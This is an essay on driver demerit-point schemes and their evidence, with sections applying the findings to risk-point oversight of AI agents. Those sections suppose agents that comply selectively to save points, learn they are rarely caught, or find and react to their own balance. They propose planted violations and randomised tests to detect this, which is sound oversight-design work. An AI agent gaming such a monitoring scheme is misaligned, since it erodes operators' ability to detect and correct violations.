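Seat belts probably explain why deaths fell so much more than crashes, since a belt does little to prevent a crash but makes it easier to survive. Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues attribute the Italian result mainly to more people wearing helmets and seat belts, rather than to less speeding or drink-driving. In the Veneto region, observed belt use among drivers rose from 54 to 83 per cent within three months and was still at that level a year later.

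In *The Costs of Avoiding Accidents*, Benedettini and Nicita (2011) use the term "selective compliance" for drivers with a limited number of points giving up the offences that matter least to them and saving their points for the ones they find most rewarding. People who feel safer with a belt on may also drive less carefully, which economists call the Peltzman effect. In Spain, however, Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues found that speeding among drivers who crashed fell by 41 per cent and drink-driving by 30 per cent.

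In other countries the improvement was brief or absent. The Czech Republic introduced points in 2006 as part of a wider change in traffic law. Montag used difference-in-differences to compare the change in deaths with the change likely without the new law. According to Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño's summary, deaths were about 30 per cent lower for three months, and then the effect disappeared. In Ireland, the national spinal injuries unit admitted 17 road casualties in the first six months of points, compared with an average of 33 in earlier years, but the improvement did not last through the next six months.

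In Al Ain, a city in the United Arab Emirates, Mehmood compared drivers' speeds in the three months before and after points were introduced and found no significant change. Mehmood attributed this to the city's lack of effective traffic monitoring. Six months of data from one city is weak evidence, but the result matches what the theory predicts when drivers are unlikely to be caught.

### Why the effect fades

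The average duration of 16 months depends partly on how long researchers collected data. Pulido, Lardelli and colleagues had data for 18 months after the change, and the meta-analysis lists their effect as lasting 18 months. Castillo-Manzano, Castro-Nuño and Pedregal wrote that the effect on deaths would take at least two years to disappear, which the meta-analysis lists as 24 months. Martínez-Gabaldón and colleagues give 40 months for the same study. Izquierdo and colleagues found that the effect held until their data ended in 2009, three years after the change, although Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño state that no effect lasted more than two years. The average is therefore probably too short, at least for Spain, but the Czech and Irish effects clearly faded while researchers were still collecting data.

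Publicity is one likely reason. The EU BestPoint project concluded that drivers at first fear losing their licence after a few offences. According to Klipp, this fear wears off once the news stops covering points, friends and family stop talking about them, and drivers rarely see police. Seven of the nine studies in the meta-analysis that found effects lasting more than a year come from Italy and Spain, where large advertising campaigns accompanied the introduction of points.

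But publicity cannot be the whole explanation. In Spain, Google searches for the points licence peaked around July 2006 and then declined quickly, while the fall in offences persisted. When Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues added the number of searches to their model, the estimated effect of points hardly changed.

Drivers may also react before a scheme starts. An earlier Italian study by Benedettini and Nicita found an "announcement effect" up to two years before points took effect. If some drivers have already slowed down by the starting date, comparing crashes before and after it underestimates the total effect. An early reaction also means that news of a penalty can change behaviour before anyone is penalised. Spain showed no such early change after parliament approved its law in July 2005.

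The third explanation is that drivers find out how rarely they are caught. Suppose a driver expects one speeding offence in 20 to lead to a ticket, and gives that guess as much weight as the experience of 20 offences. Under Bayes' rule, the estimate falls to 1 in 40 after 20 offences without a ticket, and to 1 in 200 after 180, which is six months of speeding once a day. If the police really caught one offence in 20, tickets would keep the estimate near its starting value, and the driver would have no reason to become less careful.

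This fits *How effective are demerit point systems and progressive penalty systems*, in which the Dutch road safety institute SWOV concludes that the effect is short-lived if the chance of detection is small or falls. Montag suggested that it may fall because police do less once they trust points to deter drivers. There is also some evidence that likely penalties work better than harsh ones. *Points or Prison* (Tonin, 2021) compared Italy's points, which drivers lose easily but with mild consequences, with its road homicide law, which sets heavy penalties for the rare cases of injury or death. Injuries and deaths fell more under points.

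BestPoint therefore recommends speed cameras and random breath tests to keep the real chance of detection high. It also recommends regular publicity about enforcement and telling drivers about a new point soon after the offence, to keep the perceived chance high.

A sharp early fall in crashes that later fades also suggests that points work mainly by deterring drivers, not by suspending them. Drivers need several offences to lose a licence, so suspensions cannot explain a fall in the first weeks. If suspensions were the main cause, the effect would start small and grow as more drivers reached the limit. In Spain, suspended licences stayed below 1 per cent of the total, and Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues found almost the same results after accounting for them. Benedettini and Nicita, in *Warning, Learning and Specific Deterrence*, likewise found that the deterrent effect on Italian repeat offenders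 wore off.

### What a complete log changes for agents

An operator who logs every tool call does not need publicity to make detection seem more likely than it is, but someone or something still has to recognise the violations in the log. If reviewers read 2 per cent of the log and spot half of the violations they read, the agent receives risk points for only one violation in 100. Software can check every entry, but it will keep missing any kind of violation it was not designed to recognise. The share of violations that lead to points corresponds to a driver's chance of being caught. An operator can estimate this share by planting known violations in the log and counting how many the reviewers find.

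An agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones cannot learn from experience that it is rarely caught, so its behaviour should not drift as drivers' does. It could still learn in training that it is rarely caught. An agent trained to save points may also comply selectively, giving up only the violations that don't help it finish its task. Reviewers who see few violations may start to read less closely, much as Montag suspected the Czech police of becoming less careful.

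Few drivers lost their licences while crashes were falling, so the national studies mostly measure how people responded to a well-advertised threat. They provide little evidence of how much harm an operator would prevent by restricting agents that reach their limit, and a 15 per cent fall in road deaths is no basis for predicting a similar fall in agent violations.

Operators can test their own schemes better than Spain could. Spain introduced points for all drivers at once, so researchers had to construct a comparison from Belgium and a few other countries. An operator can give a risk-point budget to half of its agents, chosen at random, and have the same reviewers check both halves without knowing which agents have a budget. A before-and-after comparison would be as unreliable as it was for Spanish roads, because new models and better instructions may reduce violations even without a budget.

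## How individual drivers behave as points build up and expire

Crash totals for a whole country cannot show whether drivers take more care as they approach the limit. That requires the records of individual drivers, which mix two opposite effects. Most people with many points offend often, so we would expect them to commit more offences in future. They are also closer to losing their licence, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful. Suppose careful drivers have 0.1 convictions a year and risky drivers have 1, and that the threat of suspension halves the rate of risky drivers who hold 10 points. Those drivers would still have five times as many convictions as careful drivers with no points, and a simple comparison would suggest that points make people drive worse.

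### Convictions beyond seven points

Pinquet and colleagues partly got around this problem using their Quebec records. They estimated how often drivers at each points total received a new conviction between 1985 and 1992, allowing for age, gender, place of residence, licence class, earlier suspensions and the time of year. If the threat of suspension had no effect, this rate should rise with the total all the way to the limit, because each conviction is further evidence that the driver offends often. A fall anywhere in that range would mean that something outweighed the difference between risky and careful drivers.

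The table gives their estimates for selected totals as multiples of the rate for a driver with no points.

| Points from the last two years | Share of sample | New convictions | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.60% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9.36% | 1.65 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 1.92% | 2.21 | 1.64 |
| 7 | 0.72% | 2.65 | 1.82 |
| 8 | 0.55% | 2.40 | 2.09 |
| 9 | 0.43% | 2.15 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 0.32% | 2.19 | 2.32 |
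| 11 | 0.06% | 2.47 | 1.69 |
| 12 | 0.04% | 1.46 | 2.25 |
| 13–14 | 0.04% | 1.77 | 1.25 |

The conviction rate peaks at seven points and is 19 per cent lower at nine. Drivers with nine points are probably riskier than drivers with seven, so the threat of disqualification must have reduced their convictions by more than 19 per cent. If the true rate never fell as points rose, a fall this clear would appear by chance fewer than five times in 100,000. The figures above 10 points are erratic because they come from only about one driver in 700.

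SAAQ's warning letter at seven points may explain why the fall begins there. The limit was also lower for most of the period, at 12 points until January 1990, so a driver with nine points was one three-point conviction away from losing the licence. Police officers may also have gone easier on drivers who were about to lose their licences. Pinquet and colleagues doubt that this was a general police policy but had no data to rule it out.

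The evidence on accidents is weaker, since the accident rate keeps rising until 10 points. Pinquet and colleagues could not separate the accidents a driver caused from those other people caused, which would hide part of any improvement. Drivers near the limit may also have watched for radar but otherwise driven as before.

Theory predicts that under Quebec's expiry rule most drivers will take less care as their offences age. The records showed the opposite, with fewer new convictions as time passed. But a driver who goes many months without a conviction is probably a careful one, and this selection may have hidden any decline in care.

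### When points began to cost money

After Quebec tied part of the insurance premium to points in December 1992, annual convictions per 100 drivers fell from 17.6 to 15.4. Pinquet and colleagues estimated the reduction at 15 per cent after adjusting for drivers' characteristics.

The new premium applied to every driver in the province, so the study had no control group. It tried to use drivers with a birthday between the announcement in August and the start in December, since the new premium gave them no reason to change their driving until their birthday had passed. The comparison showed no significant difference, but it was a weak test because it covered only four months and, on average, only one driver in twelve was still unaffected.

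Convictions also fell by more than the change in incentives would suggest. Pinquet and colleagues estimate that the premium added about 12 dollars to the expected cost of a conviction, which already carried an average fine of 130 dollars. If so, a 9 per cent increase in cost produced a 15 per cent fall in convictions. Drivers with two points had much more to lose from another offence than drivers with four, yet the data showed no clear difference between point totals. Perhaps drivers misunderstood the premium bands and overestimated the cost. Officers who knew that tickets had become more expensive may also have given more warnings instead, which would reduce convictions without changing how anyone drove.

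Pinquet and colleagues nevertheless used the 15 per cent to estimate the monetary value of the threat to the licence. For a driver with more than seven points, a further conviction was equivalent to losing 120 to 195 dollars at a 3 per cent discount rate, and 41 to 56 dollars at 6 per cent. These amounts are far below the losses of more than 2,000 dollars in the previous model's worked example. If something other than the premium caused part of the fall in convictions, drivers valued their licences more than these estimates imply.

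### What happens when three points expire

Chandler (2012), in the working paper *Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety*, took a more direct approach to the same question. For example, two Quebec drivers might each have 10 points. One has a three-point conviction from exactly two years ago and will drop to seven this month. The other's convictions are all more recent, so that driver stays at 10. If the two are otherwise alike, any difference in their later offences should come from the difference in points.

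Chandler had SAAQ's records of almost 3 million drivers from 1998 to 2010, enough to study the few who come close to the point limit. The comparison started from four dates in 2010, covered violations in the two months after the month of expiry, and adjusted for age and gender.

| Points before expiry | Offended again, points unchanged | Offended again, three points expired | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
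| 10 | 8.1% of 40,778 | 12.2% of 2,377 | About 50% |
| 14 | 5.9% of 7,682 | 10.7% of 719 | About 80% |

Drivers whose points expired offended more than the comparison drivers at every total from 9 to 14. If 9 per cent of the comparison drivers offended, which is roughly the average Chandler reports for these totals, the estimates imply increases of about 21 per cent at 9 points, 15 per cent at 11 and 30 per cent at 12. The two results in the table are therefore at the high end. Expiry made no detectable difference at 7 and 8 points.

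Drivers with three, five or six points offended slightly less after expiry, the reverse of what deterrence predicts. Chandler suspects a problem with the data, because some drivers in the comparison group may not have held a licence two years earlier, and less experienced drivers offend more. Another explanation is that drivers whose only three points are about to expire have gone almost two years without a conviction, while drivers who keep three points were convicted more recently and may still be driving in the way that led to it.

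A more serious problem is that a similar gap appears in the two months before expiry, when both groups still have the same point total. Chandler interprets this as anticipation. Quebec counts points from the date of conviction, so a violation shortly before the expiry date often leads to a conviction after it. The economic model predicts that drivers one conviction from the limit are most careful just before expiry, and on this interpretation they would be most careful some weeks earlier.

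The gap could also exist because the two groups differed from the start. Someone who takes a long car trip every July is more likely than others to have been convicted in July two years ago and to be convicted again this July. Chandler replies that such habits should produce a gap at every points total, but the gap appears only at nine points or more. This is reasonable, but the study has no period in which the two groups behaved alike.

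Chandler's choice of sample may also have inflated the result at 14 points. The analysis leaves out everyone who lost a licence between 2006 and 2010. A driver who stays at 14 points will usually lose the licence after one more conviction, so both the driver and the violation may be missing from the comparison. A driver who has dropped to 11 points can get a three-point conviction and remain in the sample. This would make the drivers who stay at 14 look more careful even if points had no effect on anyone. At 10 points, neither driver would lose the licence after one ordinary conviction, so the 50 per cent increase there is better evidence than the 80 per cent increase at 14.

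Drivers could respond to expiry only if they kept track of the dates themselves, and some apparently did. Across 760,648 violations, conviction took about 58 days for a driver with no points. Each point already on the record added about 8 days, and if the conviction would take away the driver's licence, it took another 108 days. A driver with 13 points who would lose the licence therefore took about nine months to be convicted, long enough for some older points to expire.

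### Norway's turning point at four

Norway suspends a licence for six months when a driver reaches eight points within three years. Most offences in the scheme carry three points, and minor speeding carries two. Sagberg, Ingebrigtsen and Sundfør (2016) evaluated the scheme for the transport ministry in *Prikker i førerkort ved trafikkovertredelser*. They studied 2,797,696 experienced drivers who had been free of points for three years. They grouped them by the points each collected in the year from July 2011, then counted how many in each group received new points or lost their licence in the following year.

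The share rose with each step up to four points and then fell. Drivers with six or more points did not do significantly worse than drivers with none. When Sagberg and colleagues grouped drivers by the points they had collected over two years, those with six or more again did better than those with four, but worse than those with none. *Effects of a penalty point system on traffic violations* (2017), a journal article using the same register, attributes the rise to driving style and the fall to deterrence.

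The turning point comes when one more offence can lose a driver the licence. A driver with four points can commit a three-point offence and keep the licence, with seven points. A driver with five would lose it for the same offence, and a driver with six would lose it for any offence in the scheme. Sagberg and colleagues think that the warning letter also matters, but Norway sends it at four points, so the letter alone cannot explain why drivers with six points offend less than drivers with four.

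The Norwegian tariff also reduces the problem of comparing different kinds of people. A driver with four points has two offences, and a driver with five or six usually does too, so they have offended about equally often but are at different distances from the limit. Their offences still differ, because four points usually mean two cases of minor speeding. The comparison also leaves out the 3,003 drivers who lost their licence in the first year. This removes some of the most frequent offenders from the highest group and makes that group look better.

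Most Norwegian drivers near the limit know roughly how many points they have. In a survey by Sagberg and colleagues, 86 per cent of experienced drivers with four or more points correctly reported having at least four. About 80 per cent of them knew that the limit was eight, compared with 45 per cent of a random sample of drivers. They knew much less about how many points each offence carries, and fewer than half could give the number for driving at 65 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Drivers can now log in to see their own points, according to Politiet's *Penalty points on your driving license*.

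Of the drivers with four or more points, 55 per cent said their points had made them considerably more law-abiding. People may overstate such changes, especially to researchers who contact them because of their record, but the answers are consistent with the register. *Self-reported deterrence effects of the Norwegian driver's licence penalty point system* (2019) also found that drivers without points reported driving more carefully for fear of getting them.

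Comparing drivers with different point totals does not reveal this general caution, because the scheme applies to all of them. In the economic model's worked example, drivers with zero points already faced most of the deterrence. Being near the limit adds to it, but few drivers get that close. Only 1.4 per cent of the Quebec sample held more than seven points, and Sagberg and colleagues expect the near-limit effect in Norway to be too small to show up in accident figures.

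### How long drivers stay careful

Researchers could follow the same Danish drivers before and after the country introduced points. *How Effective Are Non‐Monetary Instruments for Safe Driving?* (Abay, 2018) found that drivers with one or more points reduced their offences by 9 to 34 per cent, and that those with more points reduced them further.

Abay found a response from the first point, whereas Chandler found none below nine points. The studies may have measured different things. A driver who gains a point has usually just dealt with the police and been fined, while a driver whose points expire may not notice. Abay's figures may therefore include the shock of a recent punishment as well as the fear of losing the licence.

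*Long-term effects of alternative deterrence policies* (Abay and Kahsay, 2018) found that the Danish effect lasted for the first two years of the scheme and then faded. Conditional licence suspension, a stricter penalty, still reduced offences in the long run. The improvement was mostly limited to the type of offence for which the driver had been penalised.

In Ontario the effect of a conviction wore off much sooner. Redelmeier, Tibshirani and Evans (2003), in *Traffic-law enforcement and risk of death from motor-vehicle crashes*, examined 8,975 licensed drivers who had been in fatal crashes over 11 years. They used a case-crossover design, comparing each driver's convictions in the month before the crash with the same driver's convictions in the same month a year earlier. If convictions made no difference to crash risk, the two totals should have been about equal.

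In the month before their fatal crash, 135 drivers had a conviction, compared with 204 in the same month a year earlier. Six drivers had one in both months. Excluding them leaves 129 and 198, which implies that the risk of a fatal crash was 35 per cent lower in the month after a conviction (margin of error 20 to 45 per cent). The benefit was much smaller by the second month and no longer significant by the third or fourth.

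This design avoids the differences between risky and careful people that complicate the other studies, because a driver's personality and skill are much the same in both months. It does not account for changes in how much someone drives. If people drive less for a few weeks after a conviction, their risk falls without any improvement in their driving. The result still held when Redelmeier and colleagues used other comparison months, up to three years before the crash.

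Points seem to have mattered in Ontario, though perhaps not through the threat of suspension. Speeding convictions with points reduced the risk by 51 per cent, while those without points did not reduce it. The more serious speeding offences probably also brought higher fines, so points may not explain the whole difference. If fear of suspension were the main cause, drivers with longer records should have responded more strongly. But the reduction was about the same, at 33 per cent for drivers with up to three earlier convictions and 37 per cent for those with four or more. However, these counts cover lifetime convictions, and many of the points would have lapsed.

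A fresh conviction may therefore work largely as a reminder whose effect lasts for weeks, while a high points total can keep drivers careful for longer. The Quebec drivers in Chandler's comparison had some convictions almost two years old. If the result at 10 points is sound, those convictions still influenced the drivers, because their driving changed when the convictions expired.

### Agents that can and cannot see their balance

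An AI agent that tracks its risk points and tries to stay under the limit could behave like Chandler's drivers and become less careful when points expire. An agent that cannot see its balance should not, because the expiry itself changes nothing in its instructions or surroundings. If its violations rise anyway, the operator should look for another cause. For example, supervisors may have relaxed when they saw the lower total, or the agent may have returned to riskier tasks.

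Showing an agent its balance may therefore make it more careful near the limit, but the operator then has to expect more violations each time points expire. One precaution is to keep checking the agent's work closely for a while after many points expire.

Comparing agents' violation rates at different point totals can help show whether they respond to their totals. If agents cannot see their totals, the rate should keep rising up to the limit, because agents with harder tasks or worse instructions will collect more points and keep making more mistakes. If the rate falls near the limit, as it did in Norway, the agents may have found their totals, for example in a log file they can read. Operators stepping in as agents approach the limit would also lower the rate.

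A randomised test would give a clearer answer. Operators can choose at random which agents lose points on a given day, and tell only half of each group their balance. They should also count the violations of agents that reach the limit during the test, because excluding them would repeat the problem with Chandler's result at 14 points.

The delays in Quebec's courts are a reason to date risk points from the agent's action rather than the end of the review. Otherwise, an operator who wants to keep an agent running has an incentive to prolong the review until older points have expired.

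If a recent penalty works mainly as a reminder, an agent that starts every task without memory will lose the benefit when its next task begins. The operator can restore the reminder by describing the latest violation at the start of each task, for as long as this seems to help. The Danish results suggest checking whether such a notice prevents only the violation it describes, since an agent that stops sending unauthorised payments may still delete files without permission.

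## Whether points measure risk

A licensing authority that suspends drivers when they reach a points threshold assumes that those drivers are more likely than others to crash. It also assumes that weighting offences by points identifies dangerous drivers better than simply counting offences. Research supports the first assumption for groups of drivers, though an individual's record is a weak predictor of whether that person will crash. The evidence for the second assumption is much weaker.

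### How well a record predicts crashes

*Strategies for Estimating Driver Accident Risk* (Gebers, 1999) used the records of about 140,000 Californian drivers from 1984 to 1987 to predict who would have an accident in the next four years. The average driver had 0.2 accidents in that time. The 1,000 drivers with the most points had 453 accidents, more than twice as many as 1,000 average drivers would have.

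Quebec's points also predict accidents. *Une évaluation empirique de la nouvelle tarification de l'assurance automobile* (Dionne and Vanasse, 1997) compared 41,441 licence holders' points over two years with their accidents over the next two. Drivers with 4 to 7 points had 62 per cent more accidents than drivers with 3 or fewer, after allowing for age, gender, region and experience. The difference was 133 per cent for drivers with 12 to 14 points and 159 per cent for those with 15 or more.

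Those figures fall to 45, 90 and 90 per cent when Dionne and Vanasse also account for lasting differences between drivers that their data do not record. An authority that wants to find risky drivers should use the larger figures, because it wants points to reflect those hidden differences too. The smaller figures stop rising at 12 points, perhaps because drivers near the limit take more care.

Statistical models are poor at predicting which individual drivers will have accidents. The most accurate of Gebers's 17 models used age, gender, licence class, earlier accidents and 17 types of violation. It picked out 23,843 drivers as likely to have an accident, and 28 per cent of them did, compared with 15 per cent of everyone else. It missed 17,226 of the 23,807 drivers who had accidents. Luck and other people's mistakes play a large part in crashes, and most drivers have good records. Drivers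 with no citations made up 57 per cent of the sample and had about 43 per cent of the later accidents.

Gebers and Peck (2000), in *Using Traffic Conviction Correlates to Identify High Accident-Risk Drivers*, fitted an equation for predicting accidents to data on 76,194 Californian drivers and tested it on 76,737 others. It identified 22.8 per cent of those who had accidents. Convictions are more common than accidents and easier to predict, so Gebers and Peck also tried using predicted citations to find drivers who would have accidents, but this identified only 20.9 per cent. A method that predicted accidents and citations together identified 26.2 per cent, but they thought it would be very hard to explain to legislators and the public.

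### Whether the tariff beats a plain count

The most direct test of a points tariff comes from the Australian state of Victoria. *Relationship between Demerit Points Accrual and Crash Involvement* (Diamantopoulou, Cameron and colleagues, 1997) used drivers' offences from 1991 and 1992 to predict who would be in a crash with casualties in the following two years. It compared the number of offences, the total of official points, and a score whose weights were fitted to best predict crashes. The fitted score did significantly better than the other two.

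Of the 500 drivers whom the best models rated as most dangerous, 12.4 per cent crashed, compared with 0.76 per cent of all drivers. For a model that used age, sex, earlier crashes and licence suspensions but not the offence data, the rate among the 500 drivers it rated as most dangerous was 7.3 per cent. Offences are clearly worth recording, even though about seven in eight of the drivers rated as most dangerous by the best models did not crash.

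The fitted weights did not follow the tariff. Four-point offences predicted crashes most strongly, followed by three-point, one-point, six-point and two-point offences.

California gives one point for an ordinary moving violation such as speeding, two for a major offence such as drink-driving, and one for an accident that the driver at least partly caused. If points measured risk, a two-point citation would count twice as much as a one-point citation. Gebers tested this with logistic regression, which has the form

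ln(p/(1 − p)) = A + B₁X₁ + B₂X₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a later accident, each X is a fact about the driver, such as the number of one-point citations, and each B is the weight that best fits the data. The weight was 0.159 for a one-point (minor) citation and 0.096 for a two-point (major) citation, so a major offence counted about 60% as much as a minor one.

Part of this gap may come from tickets that the authorities dismissed after the driver took a course. Gebers counted these as citations, and each one raised the odds of an accident by 41 per cent. In a model with a separate count for dismissed tickets, each of the remaining citations raised the odds by 10 per cent. A two-point citation raised them by the same amount in the first model, so there is still no sign that major offences raise the odds twice as much as other offences.

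The averages for individual offences show the same thing. Drivers with several kinds of offence appear in more than one row.

| Offence in 1984–87 | Points | Accidents per driver in 1988–91 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.15 |
| Driving under the influence | 2 | 0.25 |
| Reckless driving | 2 | 0.26 |
| Speeding | 1 | 0.29 |
| Ignoring a sign or signal | 1 | 0.33 |
| Hit-and-run | 2 | 0.38 |
| Following too closely | 1 | 0.40 |

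Drink-drivers may have fewer later accidents than other offenders because many of them lose their licences and drive less. The table also measures how often drivers crash but not how badly, since it counts a damaged bumper and a death as one accident each. Ignoring severity can't be the whole explanation, however. *Driving offences and risk of subsequent crash in novice drivers* cites a study of young drivers in Queensland that counted only crashes with injuries or deaths. The rate of these crashes was 41 per cent higher for drivers with a speeding offence and 31 per cent higher for those with a drink-driving offence.

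Chen, Cooper and Pinili (1995) examined nearly 2 million driver records in British Columbia and, according to Gebers's summary, found that failing to yield and disobeying a signal were the offences most strongly associated with later at-fault crashes. Yet the province gave 2 points for running a red light, 3 for speeding and 10 for impaired driving, according to DriveSmartBC's *Penalty Points and How They Affect You* (about 2016). Chen and colleagues also found that earlier at-fault crashes identified up to 23 per cent more high-risk drivers than convictions did. Gebers objects that they never showed separating the offences to be a better predictor than adding them together. In Gebers's own data, knowing which of 17 violations a driver had committed was barely more useful than knowing how many.

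A 1994 report by the California DMV, the state's licensing department, found that points predicted accidents slightly better than earlier accidents or earlier citations alone. But California's points include both, so the advantage may come from combining them rather than from how many points each one carries. When Gebers compared points with a model that used citations and at-fault accidents, the points fitted the data slightly better but identified slightly fewer of the drivers who had accidents. This comparison is also imperfect, because the citations included dismissed tickets and the points did not.

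Chipman and Morgan reached a similar view in *The driver demerit point systems in Ontario*, after tracking drivers from five point levels for a longer period of four and a half years. Drivers who started with more points had more collisions throughout, but the simple frequency of convictions looked like the most promising predictor.

Point values set by judgement therefore seem to predict crashes about as well as a simple count of offences. Fitting the values to crash data improved prediction in Victoria but made little difference in California.

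### Why the first offence says so much

*PENALTY POINT SYSTEM*, an article in the newspaper Le Mauricien, also concludes from the research in Victoria and British Columbia that one fine predicts crashes so well that a second or third adds hardly anything to the prediction. The article is a weak source, and its statement that offences with many points predict crashes best does not fit Victoria's ranking. But the Quebec figures from Pinquet and colleagues are consistent with its conclusion about repeat fines, since accident rates rose by 39 per cent from no points to two (usually a single offence) and by only 18 per cent from two points to four.

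A simple probability model can produce this pattern. Suppose 30 per cent of drivers are risky and average one conviction in two years, while the rest average 0.1. After two years without a conviction, a driver has a 15 per cent chance of being in the risky group. One conviction raises this to 64 per cent, a second to 95 and a third to 99, so convictions after the second add little information.

The result depends on how rare risky drivers are. In the hypothetical population used earlier to test thresholds, only 1 per cent of drivers were high-rate offenders. A driver with one conviction in two years has a 0.3 per cent chance of being one of them. The chance rises to 4 per cent with two convictions, 37 per cent with three and 89 per cent with four. A first offence can be a good indicator of ordinary differences in risk, but an authority needs several offences to identify the few extreme drivers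 it might want to suspend.

### The exchange rate between offences

Adding points sets an exchange rate between offences. In Quebec, racing carries 12 points and running a red light carries 3, so the authority treats running four red lights as equal to racing once. Whether that rate is right depends on what the points measure. Authorities rarely explain this, as Micas objected.

If points measure the expected harm of the act, the points for each offence should be proportional to its probability of causing a crash multiplied by the damage. To use invented figures, if running a red light led to a death one time in a million and racing did one time in 50,000, racing should carry 20 times as many points, not four times as many. If points are evidence about the driver, they should be based on how often drivers who commit each offence later crash, and in California a major offence would then carry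 fewer points than a minor one. If points are a deterrent, an offence that the police rarely detect should carry more points than an equally harmful one that they usually detect.

No single set of point values can satisfy all of these aims. Few people would want drink-driving to carry fewer points than speeding just because it predicts fewer accidents, and fewer points would also give drivers less reason to stay sober. The Californian weights are a good reason not to treat the points total as a risk score, but they do not show what penalty a drink-driver deserves.

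According to Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, the road safety researchers Elvik and Vaa consider graded tariffs unreliable because they are subjective. Gebers likewise says that authorities often set points by judgement alone. Counting offences without a tariff does not avoid the problem, because it still weights them, with drink-driving counting the same as forgetting to signal.

The 1994 California report found that counting incidents over a longer period improved predictions, presumably because most drivers have so few. But Chipman (1975), in *The stability of accident and collision rates among drivers*, found that a driver's points status three or more years ago was little help in judging accident risk today. One way to use both findings is to count old offences but give them less weight.

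In *The predictive value of driver demerit points in Ontario*, Chipman and Morgan called points the best available way to identify high-risk drivers, but they could not tell how much of the extra risk came from bad driving and how much from driving more. In California, holding a commercial licence raised the odds of an accident by 67 per cent, and Gebers and Peck note that most people with such licences drive long distances for a living.

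### The American score for trucking companies

The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) tries to correct for age and exposure in its Safety Measurement System, which it uses to rank trucking companies and decide which to investigate. Some earlier research supported judging companies by their drivers' offences. FleetOwner's *Beware of lowering the bar* describes a study that linked about 75,000 drivers to 16,000 companies and gave disqualifying offences a weight of three and serious ones a weight of two. UGPTI's *An Analysis of Commercial Vehicle Driver Traffic Conviction Data* found that companies whose drivers had more convictions on average also had higher accident rates.

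In the method that FMCSA introduced in 2010, each violation found at the roadside has a severity weight from 1 to 10. The agency multiplies this by three if the violation is less than six months old, by two if it is between six months and a year old, and by one during the second year. After two years the violation drops out. For unsafe driving, the company's score is

score = sum of (severity × time weight) / (number of vehicles × utilisation factor)

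The utilisation factor accounts for how far a company's vehicles travel. For companies that mainly run articulated lorries, it rises from 1 at 80,000 miles a year per vehicle to 1.6 at 160,000. The imaginary company below has ten such lorries, each covering 120,000 miles a year.

| Violation | Age | Severity | Time weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding, 11–14 mph over the limit | 3 months | 7 | 3 | 21 |
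| Ignoring a traffic signal | 9 months | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| No seat belt | 18 months | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | | | | 38 |

The company's mileage is halfway between 80,000 and 160,000, so its utilisation factor is 1.3. Its score is 38 / (10 × 1.3), or 2.9. A company with the same violations and 20 lorries would score 1.5. If the first company has no new violations for four months, the speeding violation falls to 14 and the signal violation to 5, and the score drops to 2.0.

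FMCSA then ranks each company against others with a similar number of inspections that found violations, so a company's rank can get worse because its competitors have improved. The unsafe driving score adjusts for distance driven but not for how often the police stop the company's lorries, so a company on heavily policed roads scores worse than an equally safe one elsewhere.

At Congress's request, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the system in *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017). The review found its general structure reasonable but criticised its reliance on expert judgement that nobody had tested well enough against data. It recommended trying item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In its usual form, the probability that an inspector finds a given violation is

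P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is how unsafe the company is, which nobody observes directly. The number b is higher for violations that only very unsafe companies tend to commit, and a measures how sharply the violation separates safer companies from less safe ones. The model estimates all three from the pattern of violations, much as an examiner can work out which exam questions best distinguish strong candidates. These estimates replace the experts' weights, but they depend on which violations occur together, so they still need checking against crashes.

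FMCSA tested the method and announced in 2023 that it would not adopt it. The agency considered it too complex and saw no overall improvement in the choice of companies to investigate. It proposed instead to replace the 1 to 10 severity scale it had used for years with something close to a plain count, and in November 2024 it announced that it would go ahead. Most violations have a weight of 1 on the new scale, while violations that lead an inspector to order a driver or vehicle off the road, and unsafe driving that can disqualify a driver, have a weight of 2. All three violations in the example would have a weight of 1, so only their age would distinguish them.

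### Setting prices for agent actions

An operator with little data can start with a similarly coarse point scale. Finer distinctions are worth adding once harm records show that some violations cause more harm or predict more trouble than others. The operator should fit the point values to data from some of its agents and test them on others, as Gebers and Peck did with drivers. It also has to record harm separately from points. If reviewers judge an action's harm by its point value, the data will appear to confirm any scale.

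The Californian results suggest that an agent's record should include more than its points balance. Total accidents predicted later accidents better than at-fault accidents alone, so an operator should record every harmful incident that involved an agent, even when reviewers blame something else. Dismissed tickets were especially informative, which is a reason to keep violations in the log after their points are gone. Comparisons between agents should also adjust for exposure, for example by measuring harm per thousand payments.

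This approach works for frequent actions with modest costs. If 200 of 100,000 automatic refunds go to the wrong customer at an average loss of 50 dollars, the expected loss is 10 cents per refund. The operator can estimate the expected loss for other common actions the same way.

Setting points from records of past failures does not work for rare disasters. Suppose agents have changed the settings of a critical database 10,000 times without destroying it. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the chance of destroying it could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 per change. If the loss would be 10 million dollars, the expected cost of a change could be anything from almost nothing to 3,000 dollars. Data on other failures, such as misdirected refunds, would not narrow that range, because they may have different causes.

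Assigning the action any finite number of points also lets an agent with enough unused budget take it. The operator needs a rule outside the points system, as for the gravest driving offences, to forbid such actions or require a person's approval each time.

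## Point inflation and the resetting of thresholds

When police install more speed cameras, more drivers reach the points threshold even if nobody drives worse. Road safety research has no standard term for this, but it can be called point inflation, meaning a rise in points issued without a matching rise in risk per trip. If points become easier to collect and the authority doesn't change its threshold, the threshold has in effect become stricter.

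### Where extra points come from

The number of points an authority issues in a year is the product of five factors:

points = exposure × offences per kilometre × share detected × share convicted × points per offence

The table gives invented values for a medium-sized province.

| Factor | Starting value | A change that raises only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60 billion km | More drivers or longer journeys |
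| Offences per kilometre | 1 per 100 km | More speeding |
| Share detected | 1 in 600 | New cameras |
| Share convicted | 90% | Fewer successful appeals |
| Points per offence | 2.4 | A stricter tariff |

These values give 600 million offences, 1 million detected cases, 900,000 convictions and 2.16 million points. A 10 per cent rise in any one factor adds 216,000 points. If all five rise by 10 per cent, the points total grows by 61 per cent.

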